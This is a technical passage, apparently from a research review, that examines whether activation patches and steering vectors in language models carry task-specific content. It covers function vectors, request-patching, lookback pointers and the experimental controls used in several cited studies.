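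Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family. He also tested longer sums such as (a + b) × c in Qwen, where a classifier could easily read the inner operation. Steering towards the other operation never produced that operation's answer in 32 trials in either direction. The 95% interval for the success rate extends up to 10.9%, which rules out a large effect for that steering vector at that layer. However, he had no positive control at the same place, and steering in one of the two directions barely affected the model.

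Other heads, MLPs, or several components that have to be patched together could still carry out the operation. Eftekharizadeh recommends the verdict "not established" after a failed control, which fits this case.

### Moving more than one head

Patching a whole layer does appear to move an operation. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, overwrote the last token's activation in Llama-3 8B while it solved short word problems. In one example, the donor requires 5 + 3 and the target 11 − 7. A patch that carries only "add" should produce 11 + 7 = 18, which is neither prompt's answer. The log-probability of 18 began to rise when they patched layer 13 and peaked at layer 14. It fell at layer 15, where the patch starts to carry the donor's numbers too, and by layer 18 the patch produced the donor's answer, 8.

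Other donor problems had letters in place of numbers. When activations from a problem whose answer is x − y were patched into one that requires 5 + 3, the model preferred 2 over 8 from about layer 15. The donor had no numerical answer to copy, and a general signal of importance would not turn addition into subtraction. The result was nearly the same when the two problems had unrelated wording.

Patching can also carry a result from one kind of question to another. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the researchers patched a small set of directions at the last token of Llama-3.1-8B. When the donor was "6+8=" and the target asked about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month reached by counting to 14. In the reverse test, the donor asked for the month six months after August and the target was a sum. The model gave the donor's intermediate sum, here 14, in over 60% of cases and never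 named a month. It sometimes wrote 114 instead of 14, which the researchers counted as a success. The donor's final answer would have been "February", so the patch carried the intermediate sum.

Llama models of the size Quirke studied contain portable arithmetic content. Cheng and colleagues found the operation by itself only in a narrow range of layers, and they patched the last token's entire activation there, of which a single head's output is a small part. Quirke's failed patches may therefore be better evidence about individual heads than about whether models have reusable computations.

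### Weekdays in an invented order

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, tested whether patching transfers specific content. They told Gemma-31B that the days of the week now come in a scrambled order and asked which day follows a given one. They replaced the activation at that day's name with the activation of another day, the donor. If the patch carries the donor's identity, the model should name the day that follows the donor.

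It did so for all 42 pairs of days in each of two scrambled orders when the patch was applied around the middle of the network. When the prompt kept the normal order, the patched model always named the day that normally follows the donor day. A signal shared by all seven days could not single out one of them.

Random noise of the same length produced the expected day in 14% of cases, the same as guessing. This control adds less than the contrast between 100% and 14% suggests, because noise has no donor day and so could not favour the expected answer, however badly it disturbed the model. The real activation's 100% success rate is already strong evidence that it did more than disturb the model. A more useful control put the real activation at a neighbouring token. This still changed the answer as predicted in the earliest layers, but its success rate had fallen to chance by 45% of the way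 through the network. From there on, the model used the donor day only if the activation was at the correct token.

The possibility that the patch transfers the answer itself is harder to exclude. David and Fomin interpret the switch between orders as proof that the model takes the donor day's identity and applies the target prompt's order to it. But they took each donor activation from a prompt with the same order as the target, so the activation may already have contained the day that comes next. Patching donor activations from a normal-order prompt into a scrambled-order one would separate the two explanations.

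The clean result also depended on the model. In the smallest Gemma model, which has about 2 billion parameters, the patch worked in up to 90% of cases with scrambled orders but never with the normal order.

### Rules on meaningless tokens

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found specific content in individual heads, using prompts that give examples of a pattern for the model to complete. Each example has three arbitrary tokens, and the third repeats either the first (the rule ABA) or the second (ABB).

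The test used to find the heads includes a same-answer control. In a made-up example, the donor follows the rule ABA and ends with "cat dog", while the target follows ABB and ends with "dog cat", so the answer to both is "cat". A patch that carries the answer changes nothing, while one that carries the rule ABA should push the target towards "dog". In Gemma 2-2B with ten examples per prompt, patching the strongest head raised the predicted token's score relative to the other's by 9.02, averaged over both rules. That multiplies the odds of the predicted token by about 8,000. Wessel reports the shift in scores here and not how often the answer changed, but a general signal should not favour the token that is wrong under the target's own rule.

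Wessel then patched heads from donor prompts with ten examples into target prompts with one. The table gives accuracy on the ABA rule when the patch covers only the *induction heads*, which carry the rule to the end of the prompt. Some donor prompts shared tokens with the target and others shared none. The last column shows accuracy after patching randomly chosen heads outside the circuit.

| Model | No patch | Shared tokens | Different tokens | Random heads |
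| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

Donors with different tokens can't supply the answer, because their answer does not occur in the target. They still gave the full benefit in Llama, about two thirds of it in Gemma and half in Qwen. The random-head control shows that the choice of heads matters. But neither control rules out a generic gain, because the target's single example already shows the rule, and a patch that conveyed only "follow the pattern" could also raise accuracy.

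Prompts without examples avoid this problem. Wessel patched the induction heads together with the retrieval heads, which fetch the token to output. In Llama, ABA donors made the model repeat the first token in 72.0% of cases, and ABB donors made it repeat the second in 84.5%. A signal that was the same for both rules could not do this, since the two rates would then add up to at most 100%. But these donors ended with the same two tokens as the target, so the patch may have copied the donors' answers. When Wessel patched only the induction heads and used donors with different tokens, the rates were 38.5% and 38.0%. A general push to repeat one of the two tokens could produce these rates, unless the model repeated the wrong one much less often.

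The prompts without examples also contained no instruction that competed with the patch, and neither did the prompts in which Quirke's function vector succeeded. The test with matching answers is closer to his failed transfers, because the target's ten examples all support the opposite rule. Counting changed answers in a version of this test would show whether patching one head can override those examples.

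## Task vectors that work even when they come from another task

The positive control in Quirke's experiments was a function vector, which raised a model's success rate on prompts that didn't specify the comparison to make. Researchers build a function vector from examples of one task, and the model then performs that task. This doesn't show that the vector carries content specific to the task, because a vector from a different task might have the same effect. Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested this in two models in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), and in one of them the wrong task's vector worked about as well as the right one.

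### How to build a function vector

Language models can infer a task from examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model will probably answer "small". To do so, its attention heads have to carry information about the task from the examples to the last token. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads responsible:

1. They ran the model on many correct prompts for a task and averaged each head's output at the last token.
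2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the examples no longer demonstrated the task.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They averaged this rise over all tasks and selected the heads with the largest values, which in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J meant the top ten.

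The function vector for task t is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task:

v_t = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

Adding v_t at the last token, about a third of the way through GPT-J, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt had no examples. With shuffled examples, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8%. (These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples.)

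Function vectors made with this recipe may contain generic content. The recipe selects heads that help on average over all tasks, and it keeps any output those heads share across tasks, which could include a signal such as "the examples follow a rule" or "answer in one word". Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions from their emotion vectors, but this recipe has no similar step.

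A function vector might also work by promoting likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the country-capital vector directly into token scores, the top tokens were capitals such as Moscow and Bangkok. They also built new vectors that promoted the same top 100 tokens as the originals. With the new vectors, accuracy on capitals fell from 83.2% to 58.1%, so the output words may account for much of the original vector's effect. Accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so the original antonym vector must contain something else.

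Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found even less sign of the answers in vectors for 12 tasks and six models. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them. Correct outputs made up only 0.3 to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode "computational instructions". However, the prompts already stated the task, as in "The capital of France is", so the vector may only have needed to make the model give a short, direct answer. Steering also worked best on tasks the models could already partly do without it, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf tested 4,032 pairs of prompt wordings, but the vector always came from the same task as the prompt.

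### Patches that override the examples in the prompt

Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) provides better evidence that an activation can carry a particular task. They gave models examples of a task and copied the last token's whole activation at a middle layer into a prompt without examples. The patched models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10 to 20% without the patch. The prompt with examples ended with a different question from the target prompt, so the patch did not contain the target's answer.

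Hendel and colleagues then patched into prompts whose examples demonstrated a conflicting task:

| Examples in the target prompt | Task of the donor | Model performed the donor's task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the next letter | Make the letter upper-case | 77% |
| Give the last item in the list | Give the first item | 78% |
| Put the verb in the past tense | Give the "-ing" form | 95% |

The patch made the model do a different task from the one in its own prompt, and the answer depended on a question that was not in the donor prompt. This is strong evidence that the patch transferred specific content, because a generic signal would have helped the model with its original task.

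Such patches work only at some tokens and layers, though. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, repeated the basic experiment on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The colon just before the answer worked well as a donor token, and the best layers were usually in the middle of the network. Most of the other formatting tokens they tried did not reliably transfer the task, even though a linear classifier could identify the task from their activations. For two counting tasks, even the colon recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached with 32 examples. A patch may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong token or layer.

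### Comparing a function vector with a natural activation

Shih and colleagues asked whether a function vector puts the model into the state it would reach naturally while doing the task. For each model, they picked one setting in which steering worked well. Qwen2.5-7B converted verbs from present to past tense, with the vector added after layer 7 of 28. Llama-3.1-8B translated English words into Spanish, with the vector added after layer 8 of 32.

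Each model received 64 new prompts with ten shuffled examples, such as "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". Each shuffled prompt had a matching correct prompt with the same words in the right pairs. The researchers measured the margin between two possible answers:

margin = log-probability of the target answer − log-probability of the alternative

The alternative was another word from the same task's outputs. They compared the gain in this margin with the gain from a reference patch, which replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen block and every later block. The *normalized effect* of an intervention c is

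E(c) = mean gain in the margin under c / mean gain under the reference patch

An effect of 0 means no improvement, 1 means as much improvement as the reference patch, and a negative number means the target's margin over the alternative shrank. The reference patch raised the margin by 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. Since it also overwrites the activation after the final block, its result for the first token of the answer is what the correct prompt would produce. It is a sensible yardstick, but its success doesn't show where the model represents the task.

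| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Activation from the correct prompt, at one block only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, shortened to the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Difference between this correct and shuffled prompt, lengthened | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average of such differences over other prompts, lengthened | 0.613 | 0.085 |
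| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The function vector had a substantial effect in both models. In Qwen it raised the margin by about 2.4 nats (0.544 × 4.41), which multiplies the odds of the target over the alternative by 11. Copying the model's own activation from the correct prompt at the same block had almost no effect.

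The function vectors were also far longer than any natural change. In Qwen, the activations on the shuffled and correct prompts typically differed by a vector of length 2.74, while the function vector had a length of 210.80, 77 times as long. In Llama, the lengths were 0.78 and 20.22, a ratio of 26. When Shih and colleagues shortened the function vectors to the natural length, the effect almost disappeared. They conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the model's natural activation at that layer.

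### The patch may have come too early

The result for the natural activation is less surprising because the heads that supplied the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, well after the blocks where Shih and colleagues intervened. An activation taken after block 7 can't contain what a head adds in layer 16. The one-block patch also changed only the last token, so the later heads still attended to shuffled examples. We would therefore expect the patch to do very little even if a single activation at layer 18 held the whole task.

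Timing probably also explains part of the 77-fold difference in length. Correct and shuffled prompts contain the same words, so activations at the last token should differ little until the heads have compared the examples. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model might build its task state later or hold it at other positions. Hendel and colleagues, by contrast, searched for the best layer before their main tests. Repeating the one-block patch just after the selected heads would show whether function vectors really differ from natural task activations.

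Comparing an intervention with natural variation is still a useful test. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies how Gemma 3 states its confidence in words, reports interventions that passed it. The changed activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the normal variation between prompts of 0.90 to 1.11. Interventions at one token position affected the model's stated confidence, while changes of similar size at other positions did not, so the effect is unlikely to be due to unnaturally large changes.

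### What the two tasks' vectors might share

In Qwen, three directions did about as well as the function vector at the same length. Two of them came from past-tense prompts, so they could have carried information about the past tense as well as something more general. Only the function vector for another task is a true cross-category test. Its effect was 0.665, compared with 0.544 for the right vector. Subtracting the control as Eftekharizadeh recommends gives −0.121, which leaves nothing to attribute to the past tense. (The 95% intervals overlap widely, so the wrong vector isn't clearly better either.)

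Disturbance alone can't explain this, because the random direction had an effect of only 0.175, with a 95% interval from 0.090 to 0.270. The direction therefore matters in Qwen. However, the comparison uses only one random direction, and the model may hardly respond to it, as may also be true of the noise in the injection experiments.

It is less clear what the effective directions have in common. Suppose the question is "sing", the target is "sang" and the alternative is "walked". A general push towards past-tense verbs would raise the scores of both answers and leave the margin between them unchanged. To increase the margin, the vector has to favor the answer that fits the question. A signal such as "use the word in the question" or "ignore these mismatched examples" could do this.

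The margin also wouldn't show whether a vector made the model perform the wrong task. A translation vector might lead Qwen to answer "cantar", the Spanish for "to sing", and still raise "sang" relative to "walked", because "sang" is more closely related to the question. For the other task's vector, E therefore measures generic gain rather than content transfer. Counting how often the model performed the donor's task, as Hendel and colleagues did, would measure content transfer.

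Other studies suggest that tasks share some of the same mechanisms. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish answer-set heads, which promote the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", from correct-answer heads, which favor the right one. In Llama3-8B, disabling the top 3% of answer-set heads reduced the share of answers within the set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% of correct-answer heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced that share by only about 10%. The answer-set heads overlapped more across tasks than the correct-answer heads did, although the answers they promoted depended on the task's labels.

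Vectors built from the answer-set heads also restored accuracy on classification prompts without examples. A rise in accuracy may therefore reflect only a shift toward the right kind of answer. Such a shift can't explain the result in Qwen, where both possible answers were already of the right kind.

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) provides a second example of transfer between tasks. It applies interventions extracted from grade-school maths problems to harder maths problems and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and infers a "partially task-general reasoning signal". On the harder maths, the transferred interventions did about as well as interventions extracted from the harder problems themselves. On the science questions, the scores were only 21 to 29%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%.

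The evidence in Llama suggests the opposite. None of the four comparison directions had an effect above 0.085, and the right function vector's effect was 0.852 larger than that of the other task's vector. A general push towards Spanish words can't explain this gap, because both possible answers were Spanish. But Shih and colleagues tried only one other task, and the earlier example of garlic and silk shows that a single failed donor can be misleading. The models were also tested with different tasks, layers and strengths, so their results may differ for reasons other than the models themselves.

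### Swapping the answer labels

One candidate for a shared signal is "prefer the correct answer". Shih and colleagues tested this with two arbitrary labels, using the prompt to determine which label stood for the correct answer. They measured how steering changed the score of label 0 relative to label 1. Let g₀ be the change when label 0 is correct and g₁ the change when label 1 is correct. A "correct answer" signal should make g₀ positive and g₁ negative. The researchers split the effect into two parts:

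S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2

T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

S is the part that follows the correct answer, and T is the part that stays with the same label whichever label is correct. The average values of S and T determine the last two columns of the table.

| Model | S | T | g₀ | g₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | −0.315 | −1.094 | −1.409 | −0.779 |
| Llama | −0.250 | 0.225 | −0.025 | 0.475 |

Steering pushed Qwen towards label 1 in both cases, and more strongly when label 1 was wrong. In Llama, it had almost no effect when label 0 was correct and favored label 0 when label 0 was wrong. A "correct answer" signal would have made S positive. Without steering, Qwen could follow the labels in 93.3% of pairs and Llama in 70.3%. S was even more negative in the pairs that a model solved under both assignments, so confusion about the labels doesn't explain the result.

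This makes an abstract preference for correct answers unlikely, but other shared signals remain possible. For example, a signal to "use the word in the question" would help a model choose "sang" over "walked" but not choose between two arbitrary labels.

### Adding a vector and subtracting it later

A function vector might work by briefly triggering the task, after which the model would continue without the vector. To test this, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place any changes the layers in between had made. If those layers had already turned the vector into a separate representation of the task, the effect should survive the subtraction.

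They built eight vectors per model, covering four word tasks, and seven in each model had a clear effect. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless they subtracted it late in the network. Much of the effect first survived subtraction at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. Comparison directions had also begun to affect the answer by then, starting at blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama, so the surviving effect may not have been specific to the task.

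The early injection therefore doesn't seem to start a self-sustaining task state. This is stronger evidence about when the model uses the vector than about what the vector contains. The heads that supplied the vectors normally write to the last token in the middle of the network, and later layers read their output. If those layers also read the injected vector, subtracting it before they do would remove the effect whether the vector held a specific task or a generic signal.

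### Editing a state that the model has written down

Shih and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an edit did carry specific content. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Because they had chosen the rules, they knew exactly what the model should write after an edit.

One set of rules comes from the *quaternions*, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters. The state is one of eight values: 1, i, j, k and their negatives. Each move multiplies the state from the left. For example, i × j is k, but j × i is −k. Anyone can work out the letter by counting the moves, but the sign depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. (The model saw arbitrary letters instead of this notation. The other set of rules describes the symmetries of a square, which also have eight states and depend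 on order.)

Suppose the model has just written k. The researchers leave the written text alone and edit the activation at the token for the sign, so that it represents −k. The next state should then depend on both the edit and the next move:

| State the model uses | Next move is i | Next move is j |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k (as written) | −j | i |
| −k (as edited) | j | −i |

They made the edit at layer 12 of 28 by adding the difference between the model's average activations for the two states, restricted to 16 directions. The next sign matched the edited state in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 91% for the square. With edits in random directions, it matched in about 2% of cases. The model almost always continued from the state it had written after these random edits, so general disturbance does not explain the effect.

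A flipped sign always flips the next sign too, as the table shows, so the edit might just have supplied the next sign as a finished answer. Two controls test this possibility:

- **Changing the move.** The researchers kept the edited state fixed and switched to a move that should produce the opposite sign. The model's answer usually changed accordingly. The sign for the actual move beat the sign for the other move by 57 percentage points with the quaternions and 68 with the square. A fixed answer would have given a gap of zero.
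- **Using a donor with a conflicting continuation.** They copied the edited state from a real run in which the next move led to the opposite sign. If the donor's activation already contained its next answer, the model should have produced that answer. Instead it followed the move in its own prompt in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 90% for the square.

The conflicting donor provides the kind of check that David and Fomin's weekday experiment lacked, where donor and target used the same order of days. One experiment in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) has a similar gap. It swapped intermediate states between prompts in models that reason through internal activations instead of written text, and the output changed to the donor's answer in up to 90.1% of cases. But donor and target shared their last input, so transferring either the donor's intermediate state or its finished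 answer would have produced the same output.

A salience signal can't explain the scratchpad results either. A signal that only marks a token as important doesn't specify whether the sign is plus or minus, and it would not make the model combine the opposite sign with whichever move came next. The content was also very compact, since one direction was enough to flip the sign for the quaternions and two were enough for the square.

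The effect depended on training the model on the intermediate states. Shih and colleagues trained another version on the same moves and final answers but without those states. A linear classifier could still read the written sign perfectly from its activations, but after the edit, the model's next sign agreed with the edited state only at chance. Similarly, in Mistral-7B, agreement was 93 to 94% after training on the written states and 44 to 51% after training on final answers alone. The models trained on written states learned to use them as working memory, but other models may not. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that changing the visible numbers in a model's written working often changed its final result as expected, but in that case the model could read the new number in the text.

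In a harder version of the quaternion test, Qwen wrote its own notes, and the researchers kept only the 46% of runs that were correct up to the edit. In those runs, the next sign followed the edited state 66% of the time and the final answer followed it 72% of the time. The next-sign result fell short of the 70% threshold the researchers had set in advance. With the rules for the square, the figures were 90% and 85%.

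They also built a function vector to flip the sign in the quaternion task, and it produced the intended next sign in 64.3% of new examples. Its effect on the output was similar to that of the direct edit. But the two changes to the activation had a cosine similarity of only 0.254, and at most 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions of the direct edit. Later layers might still convert one into the other. Running the changed-move control on the function vector would show whether the vector, like the direct edit, gives the model a state to compute with or merely pushes the model towards a particular sign.

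## Patches that tell the model where to look

The answer to a prompt is often already in the prompt, and the model uses attention to find the right word and bring it to the last token. At each token, an attention head computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* at every token so far. The head takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A patch that changes the query can therefore change the model's answer without containing the answer. Several experiments have found such patches, which are more specific than a salience signal.

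### Which of two names to avoid

An early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model gave a higher score to the right name, here "Mary", than to the other name in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference across all cases was 3.56.

Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for the model's answer. Some of them detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Four others, the *S-Inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John), bring this information to the last token. The *name mover heads* copy whichever name they attend to, and the information changes their queries at the last token so that they attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

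The S-Inhibition heads could single out John in two ways. A *token signal* means "avoid the name John", and a *position signal* means "avoid the name in that place", whichever name it is. Both signals pick out the same word in an ordinary sentence. To separate them, the researchers patched in the four heads' outputs from donor sentences with different names, a different name order, or both. For example, a donor might be "When Peter and Anna went to the shop, Peter gave a drink to". Its names differ from the target's, and the repeated name comes first instead of second. The table gives the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" after each patch.

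| Repeated name in the donor | Same place as in the target | Other place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John | 3.55 (no change) | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the donor about Peter and Anna, the average is −1.96, so the model now gives "John" about 7 times the probability of "Mary". The donor contains neither name, so the patch can't have carried either one. If the patch had only erased information, the two names would have been about equally likely. The heads' output must therefore specify which position to avoid.

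Wang and colleagues summarise the table with a formula:

score difference ≈ 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok

S_pos is 1 when the donor's position signal agrees with the target's and −1 when it is reversed. S_tok works the same way for the name, but is 0 when the name is unrelated. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. On average, the formula is off by 7% of the normal difference. All six measured values are above its predictions, so a small preference for "Mary" remains after every patch, perhaps because of unpatched heads.

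The signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than a fixed position in the text. When the donor sentences had longer openings but the same distance between the occurrences, the score difference after patching was 3.57. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later used the position and token signals as separate variables in its model of the task.

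### The donor's question and the target's story

A patch can also carry a whole question. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) built 15 tasks in which a model has to retrieve one word, covering translation, factual recall, variable tracking, repeated patterns, type hints in code and questions about stories. They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and kept the 106 model-task pairs in which the model was right more than 70% of the time.

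Suppose the donor is a story set in Valencia that ends by asking for the city, while the target is a story about Bob in Paris that ends by asking for the main character's name. The researchers replaced the last token's whole activation at one layer. In Pythia-2.8b, the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the patch transfers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 13 | Bob | Nothing that affects the answer |
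| 15 to 16 | Paris | The donor's question |
| 27 and later | Valencia | The donor's answer |

The patched model answers the donor's question from the target's story, so it outputs "Paris", which is not the right answer to either prompt. At layers 15 and 16, it did this as reliably as it normally answers questions. Variengien and Winsor call this *request-patching*.

For each combination of model and task, Variengien and Winsor took the layer where request-patching worked best. They then divided the probability of the mixed answer by the probability that the model normally gives to a correct one. The ratio was at least 70% in 98 of the 106 combinations. Picking the best layer inflates this figure somewhat, but on the story questions every model had a range of middle layers where the ratio exceeded 80%. The patch worked even when the question came before the story in the donor and after it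 in the target. It was weakest in large models on the simplest task, which was to continue a repeated pattern. They suggest that these models read such a request and carry it out in the same layers, so no layer holds only the request.

The patch does more than direct attention to a word. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor patched activations from prompts with a question about a character's name into prompts with a question about the season, and the model gave the name in the target's story an average probability of 0.69. They then replaced only the attention patterns, with those from a prompt that combined the target's story with the question about the name. This raised the name's probability only to 0.14, while the season's was 0.06. So the model needs the request for the name as well as attention to the right word. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the late MLPs detect that the word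 doesn't fit the question and suppress it, but they haven't tested this.

They also used the patch to protect models against misleading text. They inserted a passage that led the model to name the wrong city. For Pythia-12b, the passage was a Russian sentence about another city, repeated seven times. They then patched in the last-token activation from one ordinary prompt that asked for the city in a different story. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12b, and from 0% to 70.5% in the smaller Pythia-410m, which had its own misleading passage. The donor's city was never the right answer, so the patch could only help by restoring the question.

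### The first drink or the second

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, moved a pointer and the item it points to in separate patches. Their stories have two characters who each fill a container, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. A simplified pair looks like this:

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Question | Answer |
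| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with coffee | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | coffee |
| Donor | Carla fills a cup with tea | Bob fills a bottle with milk | The same | tea |

The researchers patched the last token in Llama-3-70B, using 80 cases that the model answers correctly. Patches after layer 56 produced the donor's answer, "tea", in every case. Patches at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", which is not the right answer to either prompt. Tea is the first drink in the donor's story, and beer is the first in the target's. The middle layers therefore hold something like "the first drink", which the model turns into a specific drink between layers 52 and 56.

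Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as "first". One copy, the *address*, stays at the token that holds the item, and the other, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. When the model has to use the item, attention matches the pointer to the address and fetches what is stored there.

Each story has only two drinks, which leaves a gap in the argument. A patch that just made the model abandon "coffee" would also leave "beer" as the obvious alternative. Longer lists close this gap. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of 20 pairs and found that models use three kinds of pointer. A shorter version of their design is enough to tell the three apart:

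| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Ann: ale | Joe: jam | Pete: pie | Tim: tea | What does Tim love? |
| Donor | Joe: ale | Ann: pie | Pete: jam | Tim: tea | What does Ann love? |

If the patch carries the place (second), the model should output "jam". If it carries the name in the question (Ann), the output should be "ale", because the target pairs Ann with ale. A direct pointer to the word "pie" should produce "pie". A patch with no effect leaves the output as "tea".

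All three occurred in nine models from three families. The place alone determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but it explained only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from pairs close to the indicated place, so the position signal seems to blur in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that combines the three pointers to the answers of a small Gemma model. Its predictions reached a similarity of 0.95 with the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only an exact place reached 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the pairs as equally likely. A researcher who looked only for position signals and took donors from the middle of the list could easily conclude that the patch carried nothing specific.

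### Patches that miss a pointer

A patch can also fail because it moves only half of a lookback. Some of Prakash and colleagues' stories add a sentence about whether one character can see what the other does. Patching that sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, while patching the question and the tokens after it changed the answer only after layer 31. From layer 24 to layer 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of tokens together did. A pointer from one story apparently doesn't match an address from another, so the model retrieves nothing.

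The choice of donor can hide a pointer too. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) uses statements such as "My dog's name is Pepper", followed by a question about the dog. Patching the stated name from a prompt with a different name changed the answer completely, up to the late layers. Patching the word for the dog in the question had no effect at any layer, so that word holds no copy of the name, though the paper notes that it might still hold a pointer. If the donor and target prompts both ask about the same dog, and it appears in the same place in each, their pointers are the same and swapping them changes nothing.

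### Moving the concept itself

Translation prompts make it possible to move a request and a concept separately. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B five examples of translated words and then a new word to translate. In one pair of prompts, the donor translates "book" from German to Italian, and the target translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. Replacing the last token's activation at a single layer gave three results:

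| Layer of the patch | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The middle row is another case of request-patching. The patch carries "answer in Italian", and the model still takes the concept from the target. In the last row, the patch also carries the donor's concept, but the output is the same as the donor's finished answer, so the two explanations make the same prediction.

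To move the concept without the language, Dumas and colleagues patched a different token. They overwrote the activation at the last token of the word to be translated, at one layer and all later ones. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model output "book" in Chinese, combining the donor's concept with the target's output language. The patch didn't carry a finished answer, because the donor's answer was the Italian "libro". A salience signal also could not have turned the target's "lemon" into "book".

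This doesn't yet show that languages share a concept. A patch that starts at layer 0 does little more than replace the French word with a German one, which the model might translate by a separate German-to-Chinese route. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the activations for the same concept over five donors with different pairs of languages. If each activation is the sum of a shared concept and a language-specific part, the average keeps the concept:

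average = concept + average of the language-specific parts

Using the average raised the probability of the right Chinese word. If the concept and language couldn't be separated in this way, the model should have translated the average badly. Averaging over several prompts with the same two languages did not raise the probability, so the benefit came from mixing languages and not just from smoothing out noise. The same improvement appeared in the other models tested with this method, including Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

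However, one of the five donors had its input word in Chinese, so the average included the word that the model had to produce. This may explain part of the improvement. The objection applies less to another experiment, in which Dumas and colleagues put averaged activations into prompts that ask for a definition in English. None of the donors used English. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when it saw the English word itself, which is good evidence that the average held a usable concept.

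### Why a pointer falls between content and salience

A pointer can look the same as salience on the two scores for cross-category patches. It doesn't supply the donor's answer, so content transfer stays low, but it can greatly increase generic gain. In the experiment with misleading text, the patch increased Pythia-12b's accuracy by 82 percentage points, while at most 2.5% of the model's answers could have been the donor's city. Keeman's patches from rage to grief are ambiguous in the same way. The donor and target both contained a request for an emotion label, so an early patch might have carried that request instead of emotional salience.

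A pointer specifies where to look or what to look for, while the item itself comes from the target. The pointer's effect depends on which place or question the donor specifies, and a signal common to all donors can't produce this dependence.

The control it calls for is to keep the patch the same, change the item at the indicated place, and see whether the answer follows. Suppose we add a third drink to the target story, so that it mentions beer, coffee and juice in that order, and the right answer is still "coffee". The donor's answer is "tea", which comes first in its own story. We then repeat the patch after replacing "beer" with "cider":

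| What the patch carries | Answer with beer first | Answer with cider first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pointer to the first drink | beer | cider |
| A push towards the word "beer" | beer | beer |
| The donor's item or finished answer | tea | tea |
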